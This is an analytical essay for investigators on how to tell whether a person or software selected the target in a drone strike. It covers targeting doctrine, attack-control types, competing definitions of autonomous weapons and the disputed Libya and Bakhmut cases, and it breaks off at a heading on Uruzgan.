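When a target is found too late to include in a plan, fewer people handle it and they have less time, but they still divide the work. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* warns against assuming that planned targets are fixed and targets of opportunity are mobile. A truck can be a planned target, and a building can be a target of opportunity if someone has only just discovered what is inside.

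Major E. Aaron Brady (2020) gives an example based on a real attack during the American-led campaign against Islamic State. An aircrew found a column of vehicles. A controller hundreds of kilometres away then told them over a satellite radio link, "we've got approval to strike the convoy you found", and specified which bombs to use, the interval between them and the direction of attack.

The crew therefore found the target, somebody else approved it, and the controller decided how the attack would proceed and when the crew could release the weapon. The radio call does not name the person who approved the target, so even with a perfect recording, an investigator would have to ask the controller who that person was and what that person had seen.

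If a Reaper had found the convoy, the sensor operator would have kept the camera on it while intelligence analysts helped to identify the vehicles. A legal adviser and operations staff would have advised the commander with authority to approve the attack, and the pilot would have fired once the controller gave clearance. The sensor operator would then have held the laser on the target until the missile arrived. The sensor operator, rather than the pilot, is therefore the last person able to make the missile miss, by moving the laser away. The people who identify a target and those who fire may also be operating different aircraft. In Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in 2010, a Predator crew followed a group of vehicles and helicopters attacked them.

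Even here, the joint force commander makes some of the choices in advance. Under the American manual, the commander sets priorities, along with criteria for targets that need a quick response, and may delegate the authority to validate those targets. According to Ekelhof's ICRC post, crews on such missions receive only the information they need to attack effectively, and sometimes do not know what type of target they are attacking.

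Outsiders can reconstruct these roles only in outline. The detailed American procedures are in ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), whose distribution is restricted. An investigator should ask the operating state which procedure applied on the day of the strike, and should not assume that the public manuals were followed where evidence is missing.

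### Three types of terminal attack control

The controller in Brady's example announced "Type 2 control". The term comes from close air support, in which aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops and a controller must clear them to release their weapons. *Joint Publication 3-09.3*, the American doctrine on the subject, has three types:

- Under Type 1, the controller clears each attack separately and must see both the attacking aircraft and the target.
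- Under Type 2, the controller still clears each attack but cannot see the aircraft, the target or either of them, and relies on other information, such as video or an observer's report.
- Under Type 3, the controller clears several attacks within one engagement, subject to restrictions such as a boundary, a time limit or a set of permitted targets. The crew then decides when to attack and what to hit first, while the controller follows events and can still call a halt.

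A radio recording usually shows which type of control was used, because the controller says "cleared hot" for a single attack under Types 1 and 2 and "cleared to engage" under Type 3. The revision after the 2009 edition changed the discussion of all three types and added material on aborting an attack after launch, so the investigator should use the edition in force on the day of the strike.

It also matters whether the person who gave clearance over the radio had the authority to do so. Under NATO's *ATP-3.3.2.2* (2022), a joint terminal attack controller must hold a certificate. A forward observer, who is trained to direct supporting fire, is not qualified to control an air attack.

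### When the delegate is software

Under Type 3, one person authorises in advance the choices another person will make. A commander who launches an autonomous drone with the same boundary, time limit and list of targets might claim to be doing nothing new.

Part of that claim is sound. A commander can write down the restrictions for software as well as for a pilot, and an investigator can later compare them with the flight. The commander also needs grounds for trusting either one, which come from training and certification for a pilot and from testing for software. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) develops this idea into an "advance control directive", modelled on the directives in which patients decide what doctors should do once they can no longer speak for themselves. Commanders would work with a system in simulations and trials, slowing down fast decisions so that people could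 examine each one, and would then authorise its future actions in an explicit contract.

Such a directive would give investigators a valuable document. But a doctor carrying out a patient's directive can recognise a situation the patient never imagined, and an autonomous weapon may not be able to. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems will behave predictably enough to meet the ethical and legal concerns.

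The larger difference is whether anyone knows the specific target at the moment of attack. A controller who gives a Type 3 clearance may not know which truck the crew will hit first, but the crew knows when it releases the bomb. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) identifies the core problem with autonomous weapons: the user neither chooses nor knows the specific target, time or place of the attack. If the program alone chooses the truck, nobody knows which one it will hit. The program also cannot send a warning that the trucks seem to be full of families unless somebody has foreseen that case and built in a way to report it.

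Unlike a program, a pilot who ignores the boundary can also face a court martial. The comparison with Type 3 is therefore strongest for a drone that attacks a few vehicles somebody has already seen and described, within minutes and on open ground, and weak for one that searches a district for anything resembling a military vehicle.

### Software in the early steps

Software may also have influenced a strike long before any weapon left the ground. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out that an autonomous weapon carries out targeting decisions only during the mission, while targeting support software can contribute anywhere from developing target lists to assessing damage. Such software may describe a situation, predict what the enemy will do or recommend what to do, including what to target.

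By mid-2025, armed forces were reportedly already using AI software to nominate and rank targets, according to Blanchard and Bruun's survey. One method compares a person's daily movements and contacts with those of people already under suspicion. During missions, Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person arrives at a given place. An American company has advertised a chatbot to help choose a munition for a particular target, and NATO announced in April 2025 that it had acquired an "AI-enabled warfighting system". Blanchard and Bruun think using AI to set a campaign's overall goals is still more an aspiration than a reality.

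When Ekelhof wrote, it took at least three technicians to monitor and report on the video from one drone, and analysts could process only 10 to 15 per cent of the data. The Pentagon set up Project Maven to automate some of this work. Simpler programs already estimated the effects of weapons and the harm to civilians, so even a strike that nobody would call autonomous may use software at several points.

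Ekelhof argues that software filtering what analysts see can influence the choice of target at least as much as software on a weapon. If a program labels an object "weapon" or a person "combatant", that label may pass from the analyst's file to the lawyer's and then to the commander's. Omissions are harder to trace, because an analyst who is never shown footage of children entering a building has no reason to look for it.

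Blanchard and Bruun say that the user approves the output, by interpreting it and making the particular targeting decision. Under the published doctrine, this should involve more than one person, because a target that software nominates in the second phase would still have to pass the intelligence, operations and legal reviews and then get the commander's approval. These reviews protect civilians only if the reviewers consult something besides the program's own conclusion, and automation bias makes them less likely to do so.

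### Does only the last decision count?

Ekelhof would ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions, an arrangement she calls "distributed control". She suggests that asking whether the F-16 pilot had meaningful control may be the wrong question. In her view, target selection happens mainly in the second phase, before anyone has picked a weapon, so people who debate only weapons and their operators overlook it.

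Other participants in the UN talks have emphasized the later part of the cycle. In 2018, Estonia and Finland called the "final interaction" between a human and a weapon before it delivers force the most critical point. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) quote the two states with approval in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*. They also cite Brazil, which argued that most obligations under the law of war concern the use of a weapon, particularly the decision to engage.

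Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise the Dutch government's "wider loop", an approach close to Ekelhof's, under which commanders exercise control while planning an attack. They accept that this may work when people know beforehand that a target exists and where it is, but it offers little help with targets of opportunity, which nobody has planned for. Where civilians are present, the state still has a duty to protect them but loses the ability to do so, because nobody acting for it can influence what happens once the weapon is on its way. This danger grows if the drone circles for hours.

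Even they give weight to the earlier decisions. They would normally require a human to choose the target, but for a planned attack they would let the program select it if a person then approves the attack, since people have already made the real decision. The approver only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020) likewise reports that most participants in the debate want human control to mean more than a chance to abort at the last moment.

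Ekelhof is more convincing about where in the targeting cycle people choose targets. In her F-16 example, which is hard to answer, a pilot presses a switch on a computer's cue above a compound he can't see, so he has not selected anything. Amoroso and Tamburrini are more convincing that planning cannot establish who is standing next to the target at the moment of attack. Distributed control also makes investigation harder, because when a dozen people contributed to a decision, a ministry can answer every question about one of them by pointing to another. Ekelhof herself warns that adding software to the chain could leave nobody accountable. The investigator should therefore insist on a named person for each step.

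### The decision table

The investigator can fill in a table with one row for each step of the targeting cycle, recording who or what decided, when, on what information, and who could still have stopped the attack.

Working backwards from the impact is easiest because the last events are usually the best documented. Each row should name a person and post, or a program and its version. Where the evidence does not show who decided, the entry is "unknown", even if a manual specifies who should have. If a weapon has more than one mode, the row should also record which one was in use. Blanchard and Bruun mention the American Patriot air-defence system, whose operator engages the target in manual mode, while the system does so itself in "auto-fire" mode.

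The information column should distinguish what a person examined from what was merely available, and give the age of that information. When a commander approves a target using a week-old photograph, the approval is based on who was there a week earlier. In the last column, a name counts only if that person had the authority to stop the attack, a working means of doing so and some way of learning that something was wrong.

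The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* discusses a strike that kills six noncombatants, and objects to considering only the operator and not the weapon's designers or the campaign planner who authorised its use in that area. For an autonomous drone, the investigator should add rows for the designers' and planner's decisions above the first row.

The two strikes below are invented. In the first, targeting support software flags a building as a workshop where the enemy assembles drones, and the next day a remote pilot destroys the building with a laser-guided missile fired from a drone.

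| Step | Who or what decided | When | On what information | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominate the target | Software | Day 1, 09:00 | Phone locations, vehicle movements, aerial images | Analyst, commander |
| Vet the intelligence | Intelligence analyst | Day 1, 11:00 | The software's summary and score | Analyst, commander |
| Review the law and the expected harm | Legal adviser | Day 1, 14:00 | The analyst's file, which repeats the summary | Commander |
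| Approve the target | Commander | Day 1, 16:00 | The same file and the legal advice | Commander |
| Choose the weapon and aim point | Weapons planner | Day 1, 18:00 | The file and images of the building | Commander |
| Confirm the target | Pilot and sensor operator | Day 2, 10:05 | Live video of the building, with nobody outside | Pilot, sensor operator, commander |
| Fire | Pilot | Day 2, 10:10 | Live video and the commander's order | Sensor operator, by moving the laser |

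In the second strike, a commander orders an attack on a particular landing ship at a naval pier. A drone with no link to an operator flies there, recognises the ship with its camera and chooses where on the hull to hit it.

| Step | Who or what decided | When | On what information | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominate the target | Intelligence analyst | Day 1, 09:00 | Satellite images and intercepted messages | Analyst, commander |
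| Vet the intelligence | Second analyst | Day 1, 11:00 | The original images and messages | Second analyst, commander |
| Review the law and the expected harm | Legal adviser | Day 1, 14:00 | The images and a map of civilian berths | Commander |
| Approve the target | Commander | Day 1, 16:00 | The images, the legal advice and the estimate of harm | Commander |
| Choose the weapon and aim point | Weapons planner, who left the aim point to the software | Day 1, 18:00 | The drone's test results | Commander |
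| Launch | Launch crew, on the commander's order | Day 2, 10:00 | An image taken at 09:30, with the ship still at the pier | Launch crew and commander, until launch |
| Confirm the target | Software | Day 2, 10:40 | Its camera image, compared with stored images of the ship | Nobody |
| Choose the point of impact | Software | Day 2, 10:40 | Its camera image | Nobody |

### What a check of the trigger misses

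An investigator could check only whether a person made the last decision before impact. The workshop strike would pass because a pilot fired while watching live video, while the ship strike would fail because software made the last two decisions. This check is appealing because it needs evidence of only one moment, which is more likely to have left a record than a conversation between analysts the day before.

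But the pass is too generous. The pilot confirmed that this was the building in the order and that nobody was outside, but video of a roof could not show whether anyone assembled drones underneath it. The analyst, the lawyer and the commander all relied on the software's summary. As a result, five people and a planner handled the target, and none of them examined the evidence that it was a workshop. A person did select the target under the UN and American definitions, but the strike fails Gubrud and Altmann's stricter rule. The decision would have been much better if the analyst had opened the original images and phone data and independently reached the same conclusion, yet the trigger check would have given the same result.

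The ship strike deserves a more favourable finding on who chose the target, because two analysts examined the original evidence and a commander named one ship. The strike therefore doesn't fit the UN group's description. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that in many situations a weapon can lawfully perform targeting tasks without direct human input, if the state follows steps like NATO's and humans still make the critical decisions about when and how to use it. By that test the commander's decision counts, even though it came eighteen hours before the software's.

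The choice of aim point needs its own check, because the expected harm to civilians depends partly on where the weapon hits. In a conventional planned strike, the planners make that choice. For a warship with water on one side and a closed naval pier on the other, moving the aim point a few metres along the hull makes little difference to civilians. If the commander had named an apartment block with a command post in one corner, the software's choice of aim point could have decided which residents died, and no human would have made the judgement that proportionality requires.

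The failing result does reflect one real defect, because nobody could stop the drone for forty minutes. If the landing ship had sailed at 10:05 and a ferry of similar shape had taken its place, the commander's careful choice would not have protected anyone on the ferry. Amoroso and Tamburrini would fail the strike on this point because they want a person to confirm that nothing has changed. Under the December 2025 draft's measure on deactivation, the strike would pass only if the drone could have neutralised itself. Boulanin and colleagues would also consider controls on the surroundings, such as keeping civilians out of the area during the attack. If the commander had good evidence that no civilian vessel could reach that pier, the forty minutes would matter much less.

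## Classifying strikes that are partly human and partly machine

In both invented strikes, on the workshop and on the landing ship, the weapon hit the object a commander had named. Many drones rely more on software, which keeps making decisions after the last human decision, and the weapon may hit something nobody named.

To classify a strike of this kind, rather than the drone used, an investigator needs to know what a person last decided, what the software decided afterwards, and how long and how far the weapon acted alone.

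### Guidance to a target the pilot has marked

In terminal guidance, a pilot flies a drone towards a vehicle, marks the vehicle on the screen and lets software steer the rest of the way. This is useful because jamming or terrain often cuts the pilot's link to the drone near the end of a flight. The pilot has chosen the vehicle, and the software locates it in each new video frame and works out how to steer towards it.

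American policy treats such a weapon as semi-autonomous. Under the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, choose the moment to fire and home in on the selected target at the end, provided that the operator still decides which targets to engage. The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, so it doesn't cover a Reaper's laser-guided missile.

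Terminal guidance therefore leaves little doubt about who selected the target, but it is harder to tell whether the pilot's judgement was still valid at impact. If a drone loses its link 1 km from the target while flying at 25 m/s, it flies without the pilot for 1,000 ÷ 25 = 40 seconds. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 40 × 1.4 = 56 m in that time, so anyone within 56 m of the target when the link failed, an area of about one hectare, could be standing beside it when the drone arrives. A car at 50 km/h could come from more than 500 m away. If the link fails at 200 m, the drone flies without the pilot for only 8 seconds, and the pedestrian covers 11 m.

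A delay of forty seconds between the pilot's last image and the strike is tolerable when the target is a tank in open ground. The image can show that the surrounding hectare is empty, and the tank will still be a military objective when the drone reaches it. The software also has little else in view that it could mistake for the tank.

The same software is much harder to defend at a petrol station. A driver paying in the shop, 20 m from the pumps and out of the camera's sight, can be back at the car in 14 seconds. An army fuel lorry may pull out and a family car may take its place. Burning fuel can also kill people who would have survived the explosion alone. The pilot marked the target in both places, but the pilot's estimate of harm to civilians remains valid throughout the flight only in open ground.

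Even on open ground, the pilot needs to have been able to see whether anyone was there. At 1 km, a camera with a 90-degree field of view covers a strip 2 km wide. If the image is 1,280 pixels across, each pixel spans about 1.6 m, too coarse to show a pedestrian. A lens with a 10-degree view covers 175 m at about 14 cm per pixel, which is wide enough to include the 56 m on either side of the target. An investigator told that "the area was clear" should ask which lens the pilot was using.

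### When the software may switch to another object

Smoke or a row of trees can hide the marked vehicle for a few seconds. When the view clears, the software has to identify the vehicle again, and it may pick the wrong object.

When a pilot marks one vehicle and the drone hits another, the classification depends on what the designers allowed. If the program searches only for the marked vehicle and breaks off when it can't find it, the hit is an error in carrying out the pilot's choice. If the program accepts any similar vehicle as a substitute, the software selected the target, and the pilot in effect chose only a type of vehicle. A single wreck may not show which program was on board, but a series of strikes might, if drones that lose their target regularly hit other vehicles instead of empty ground.

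The American definition allows some uncertainty. It counts "fire and forget" missiles and those whose seekers lock on only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided crews follow procedures "to maximize the probability" that the seeker has only the selected targets in view when it switches on. An investigator can test that condition by asking how wide the seeker's view was, how long the missile had been flying and what else was on the road. A missile fired at the only convoy on a desert track easily qualifies, but the semi-autonomous label would be hard to defend for one fired at a motorway during rush hour.

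The UN text makes no such allowance for probability. It covers systems based on what they can do, so a strict reading might include any missile whose seeker can lock onto the wrong object, which is probably more than the delegations meant. For a single strike, it is more sensible to ask whether the software was allowed to attack a substitute target.

### A loitering munition with a list of target types

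A loitering munition circles over an area until there is something to attack. Some models send video to an operator who picks the target. Others carry a list of target types, and people choose only the list, the area and the launch time. The software then selects which object to attack and when, and does not attack if it finds no target.

The Israeli Harpy, which hunts for radars, can stay over its target area for up to nine hours, according to an article in The Verge reproduced in Rešlová's teaching case for the ICRC, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A pedestrian could walk 45 km in that time. The people who launch a Harpy therefore cannot know from what they saw beforehand who will be standing near the radar, so they have to justify using it by the kind of target and the choice of area.

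Weapons triggered by their victims are not new. In Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations counts the anti-personnel mine as an autonomous weapon, but the American directive excludes mines. Unlike a drone, a mine stays where it was placed, so people can fence off the ground around it.

Every standard classes a strike from a list of types as autonomous. Under the directive, even "a particular model of tank" is a type and not a specific group of targets. The standards differ over whether the strike is acceptable, and for the ICRC that depends largely on the list. A list of only one model of air-defence radar is narrow. The Turkish manufacturer STM announced in 2025 that its Kargu drone, fitted with a new seeker, could detect "all types of RF-emitting systems", meaning anything that transmits radio waves, which would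 include ambulances. STM's general manager called the combination of drone and seeker "fully autonomous". An investigator would need the list that was on board on the day of the strike, because a drone may not attack everything it can detect.

### One operator and many drones

The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that require humans only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). If 64 attacking drones arrived within two minutes and one operator had to approve each interception, the operator would have less than two seconds for each. A person would still make the last decision, but the software would already have identified each attacker, assigned an interceptor to it and selected which request appears first.

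The investigator should classify each engagement separately, however many drones were launched together, because a person may select some targets and the software others. If an operator sends ten drones against a column of trucks, nine may attack the column while the tenth loses it and its software selects another truck on the next road.

Large numbers of drones are still a clue to autonomy. Kallenborn argues that when hundreds fly together, individual operators are unlikely to be controlling each one, because people can't keep track of so many. But drones following programmed GPS routes would look similar, and that kind of autonomy worries arms controllers much less. A group that changes its behaviour in response to events is a stronger clue, but it shows only that software is coordinating the drones, and a person may still have chosen what they attack.

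### Firing unless a person objects

In a veto system, the software selects a target, shows it to an operator and fires when a countdown ends, unless the operator stops it. A person's last active decision may have been to switch the system on, hours earlier.

The directive classifies this as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, in which the operator must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". It seems right to say that an operator who does nothing has not intervened, and on that reading the UN text also treats it as autonomous. An operator who does not respond may have agreed, been looking at another screen or never received the picture.

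The simplest test is what happens if nobody touches the controls. A system that fires only with the operator's approval and one that fires unless the operator vetoes the strike may show the same image with the same countdown. If the link breaks, only the second system fires.

Under the directive, most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this in urgent cases. The exceptions include certain veto systems that protect bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones, but only when the targets are equipment. An American veto system that attacked people would fall outside this exception, and an investigator could ask to see the approvals.

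### A mode that changes when the link fails

A drone may take off under a pilot's control and change mode when jamming cuts the link. Some drones then fly home or land. Others continue to the target the pilot had marked. *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, a newsletter post by craigssmith, describes systems that can keep flying under jamming and complete the strike after a person has chosen the target. A drone might also start looking for its own target. It would then work like a loitering munition with a list, even though a pilot was watching its video a minute earlier.

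Before 2023, US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft lost its link, it not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 text omits that sentence and instead requires senior officials to approve weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. It also requires a weapon that can't finish an engagement within the intended time and area to stop or get further input from the operator. If jamming has cut the link, the weapon can't get that input and has to stop.

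A state might argue that a person authorised the change of mode before take-off. Türkiye's statement on the last day of the September 2026 session allows for this argument. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the UN group's report does not rule out autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". A person may have authorised the change of mode, but that doesn't show that anyone chose the target.

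Most of these strikes can be classified by checking whether a person chose the target before the link was lost. If the pilot marked a truck at 14:03:10 and lost the link at 14:03:20, a person selected the truck. If the link failed before the pilot marked it, the software selected the truck, unless somebody had picked that truck before launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that once a drone is jammed, only what people entered before launch remains relevant to liability. That is true of a drone that flies without a link from the start, but if a pilot marked the target in flight, that choice is relevant too.

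### How the standards class each case

The table applies the four standards to the strike itself. In the UN column, "human" means that people determined the specific target or group, and "machine" means that they did not.

| Case | UN text, 2026 | US directive | ICRC | Gubrud and Altmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance to a marked target | Human | Semi-autonomous | Not an autonomous attack | Met if a person judged the target from the video |
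| Guidance that hits another object | Machine if the software could take substitutes, otherwise a human choice that went wrong | Autonomous if the design allows substitutes, semi-autonomous if the switch was a fault | Autonomous if the software selected the substitute | Not met for the object hit |
| Loitering munition with a list of types | Machine | Autonomous | Autonomous, and acceptable only within limits and against objects that are military by nature | Not met |
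| One operator, many drones | Human if a person determined each target or the specific group | Semi-autonomous on the same condition | Not an autonomous attack on the same condition | Met only if a person judged the targets, but supervision is enough against incoming missiles and shells |
| Fires unless vetoed | Machine, unless a person had already chosen the target | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous, with the same limits as for the loitering munition | Not met, except against incoming missiles and shells |
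| Mode changes when jammed | Human if a person chose the target before the link failed, machine if the drone searched afterwards | Semi-autonomous if it only continued to the chosen target, autonomous if it searched | Autonomous only if it searched | Met only if a person had judged the target |

The standards mostly agree on who selected the target. They differ more on whether a machine's selection is acceptable and on how much the person may rely on software. In the two best-known reports of autonomous killing, however, the main difficulty is establishing what happened.

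### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself with a camera and image-recognition software. In 2020, during Libya's civil war, forces of the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord drove Khalifa Haftar's troops away from Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops.

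The passage attributes these attacks to uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", and names the Kargu-2 as an example of an autonomous weapon. It says operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". Newspapers took this as the first report of machines hunting people on their own.

The wording supports a weaker claim. The "or" leaves open which weapon hit which convoy, and a drone that does not require a link may still have had one. The Verge's article points out that the Panel never says outright that an autonomous drone killed anyone. Kallenborn told The Verge that the report "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more sceptical, noting that missiles and howitzers were also used in the fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties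 to any one weapon.

The Panel was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, so it mainly needed to show that the Kargu-2 had reached Libya. It lists the transfer, which it identified on 27 May 2020, and provides an infographic about the drone. The report contains much better evidence for other incidents. After an attack on a military academy in Tripoli in January 2020, a Libyan technical committee collected fragments and identified a Chinese laser-guided missile, which suggests human control because somebody normally has to aim the laser. The report contains nothing comparable for a Kargu-2 strike.

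İsmail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency, denied the claim. He said the country had the technology, but that "navigation to the target is also done under human control", according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. STM's chief executive also denied autonomous attacks and spoke of "a manual operator pressing a button", the EurAsian Times reported. Both men had an interest in denying the claim, and a person can control the flight to an area while software chooses the target there. But the Panel's passage contains no evidence to refute them.

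STM advertised that the drone could use machine learning to act against vehicles and people, but that doesn't settle the matter either. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), gives about as little credence to a contractor's boasts as to a government's denials, and concludes that it is "impossible to say" whether anyone used an autonomous weapon. If the drones could carry out the whole attack and tell different targets apart, they would meet most definitions of an autonomous weapon. If they only locked onto and tracked objects, they were closer to heat-seeking missiles.

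To verify the claim, the Panel would first have needed to identify a particular strike, with its time, place and victim. It could then have looked for wreckage with a serial number, the software version and operating mode in any surviving memory, and the operator's video and commands from the same minutes. A recording of a person marking the convoy would have supported the Turkish account, while settings that gave the drone only an area and a type of target would have supported the newspapers' account. On the available evidence, the strike should remain unclassified.

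### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported a test that had taken place about two years earlier, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone company Aero Center, gave the account at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

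Ten quadcopters flew to the front near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut. They covered 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes and then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which software searched for targets, according to dev.ua. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that there was no video or connection. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. The article adds that his company has not repeated the trial.

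If the account is accurate, the attack was autonomous under all four standards, because people chose only the area and the software chose the targets within it. The ICRC would ban such an attack because the targets were people. A pedestrian could have walked 840 m during the ten-minute approach alone, so the operators would have had to be sure that nobody except Russian soldiers could enter the area, not even their own troops.

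The evidence that the drones killed anyone is indirect. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), piloted drones that inspected the area afterwards found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the testers concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. The front was heavily contested, so the soldiers could have died from shelling or another drone, or before the test began. Castellanos-Jankiewicz nevertheless treats at least two deaths as established.

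Kokhanovskyy sells drones, so he has a reason to make them sound effective. The government has reasons to stay silent. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially says it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without a human, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). A Ukrainian commander said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, but he was speaking for his own unit. The test probably took place, since a named manufacturer described it in some detail, but it is less certain that it killed anyone.

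Verification would have required images from shortly before the launch that showed the soldiers alive, or at least showed no bodies. The inspection video, with its time and location, would have had to show matching wounds and drone fragments. Investigators would also have needed to know where each of the ten drones came down and what else had fired on the area. To confirm that software chose the targets, they would have needed the program, the boundary the operators entered and any video stored on board. According to Small Wars Journal, drones without a link may leave no operator logs or video feeds. The drones' own memory is therefore especially valuable, and recovering a drone that crashed without exploding might have been enough to settle the question.

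### Questions for sorting a new case

An investigator can take the questions in this order:

1. Which weapon hit which object, when and where? Without at least an approximate answer, the strike stays unclassified, as in Libya.
2. Did a person designate that object, or a specific group that included it, before the weapon attacked? If people gave only an area or a type of target, the software selected the target. Silence during a veto countdown doesn't count as a designation. If the answer is yes, go to question 4.
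3. If the designated object was not the one the weapon hit, was the software allowed to take a substitute? If so, the software selected the target. If not, a person selected a target and the weapon missed it.
4. When did a person last see the target and its surroundings, and how far could people and vehicles have moved before impact? If civilians could have reached the target in that time, the human choice may be genuine and the strike still unlawful.
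5. If the software selected the target, did its list include people, or objects that are military only through their use? What limits did it have on time and area, and could anyone have stopped it?

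## What ordinary drone operations record, and what the records prove

Neither the strikes in Libya nor the test near Bakhmut left a public record of what any person saw or ordered. A crew that flies an armed drone by hand can hardly avoid creating records, because the pilot needs video, a link to carry commands and usually somebody's permission to fire, and all three tend to leave traces. Altmann points out that armed forces routinely record their remote attacks. An investigator who knows the operating procedure can therefore list, in order, the traces a piloted strike should have left before asking for any evidence.

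### A strike by a large drone

Large drones leave many traces because each flight involves many people who have to talk or write to one another. Dickinson, in *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors*, says one 24-hour patrol by armed Predators or Reapers needs about 350 people, many of them contractors. They also work far apart. When a Predator killed American troops in Helmand, the people involved were at a base in Afghanistan and in Nevada, Indiana and California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*.

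For an MQ-9 Reaper, the investigator should expect roughly this sequence:

1. The launch crew near the runway hands the aircraft to the mission crew. Both stations should have the time and the names. The switch to the satellite link gives a second way to date the handover.
2. The crew receives its task. A planned target comes with an order and a target file. For a target of opportunity there are only voice and chat messages, often including a "nine-line" brief, a standard set of items such as the target's position, its description and the whereabouts of friendly troops.
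3. The crew identifies the target. This leaves video stamped with time and coordinates, the crew's conversation over the intercom, and chat with analysts who are watching the same video elsewhere.
4. Somebody with authority clears the attack, by radio or in writing, and a headquarters should log the time.
5. The pilot arms and releases the weapon. The crew reads a checklist aloud, commands leave the control station, and the aircraft's telemetry (the measurements it sends about its own state) shows that a missile has gone.
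6. The sensor operator holds the laser on the target until impact. The video shows where the crosshairs were.
7. The crew and the analysts assess the damage, which produces more video, a first report and sometimes a casualty assessment.

The station and the aircraft should also log every interruption of the link. If the missile was launched during an interruption, nobody could have ordered the launch in real time.

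Of these traces, commands are much better evidence than video for telling a pilot from a program. Video shows that somebody could have been watching, but a drone can send pictures home while its software picks the target. If the log shows that an operator designated a truck and then ordered the release, over a working link, a person selected the truck. Altmann would add a camera on the console to film the operator's hands. Without one, the investigator has to connect the command to a person through voices, crew lists and interviews.

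The recorded times should follow the order of the steps. If a clearance is logged later than the weapon's release, somebody fired without permission, somebody wrote the entry late, or two clocks disagree. The clocks are worth checking first, since a crew in Nevada and a commander in Afghanistan are twelve and a half hours apart in winter. An event that appears in two records shows the difference between their clocks. If the flash of impact is at 10:10:20 in the video and at 10:10:50 in the headquarters log, the log runs 30 seconds ahead, and a clearance logged at 10:10:05 came at 10:09:35 on the video's clock.

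### A strike by a small drone

A first-person-view drone in Ukraine may have a crew of two or three people in a cellar, with no lawyer or distant analysts. They leave far fewer traces. Many pilots' goggles can save what they display to a memory card, and a ground station may save another copy. An overlay often shows the battery voltage, signal strength and flight mode. If the pilot marks a vehicle for terminal guidance, the recording may also show the box around it. That box is about the best evidence of a human choice that such a drone can leave. Units also keep flight logs with the time, pilot, target and result, and a second drone often films the strike from above.

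The explosion usually destroys whatever was stored only on board, such as the flight controller's log, the settings and the guidance program, though fragments sometimes survive and investigators can occasionally read them. The ground station has only what the link delivered before it broke. If the link fails 200 m from a truck, with 8 seconds still to fly, the goggles recording ends in static with the truck in the middle of the picture. The recording would look the same whether the drone flew straight on without guidance, software steered it to that truck, or the software lost the truck and the drone hit the car behind it. The investigator needs the second drone's video to learn which vehicle the drone hit, and even that doesn't show why.

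Ukraine gives its units a strong reason to keep video. Under a bonus scheme that began in 2024, units upload recordings of their strikes, officials check them, and the units receive points to spend on drones and other equipment in a state-run online market called Brave1. In 2025, destroying a tank earned 40 points and damaging one earned 20. That autumn the government raised the reward for killing a soldier from 6 points to 12. It revises the point values as its military priorities change, so an investigator should use those in force on the day of the strike.

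The scheme is useful because it creates a copy of the recording outside the unit, which the pilot's commander can't quietly delete. It has two weaknesses as evidence of human control. The points depend on the target and the damage, so a recording can earn them without showing who chose the target. Units also have no reason to submit recordings of strikes that missed or killed civilians, which are the strikes a war-crimes investigator is most likely to ask about.

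### Uruzgan, 2010

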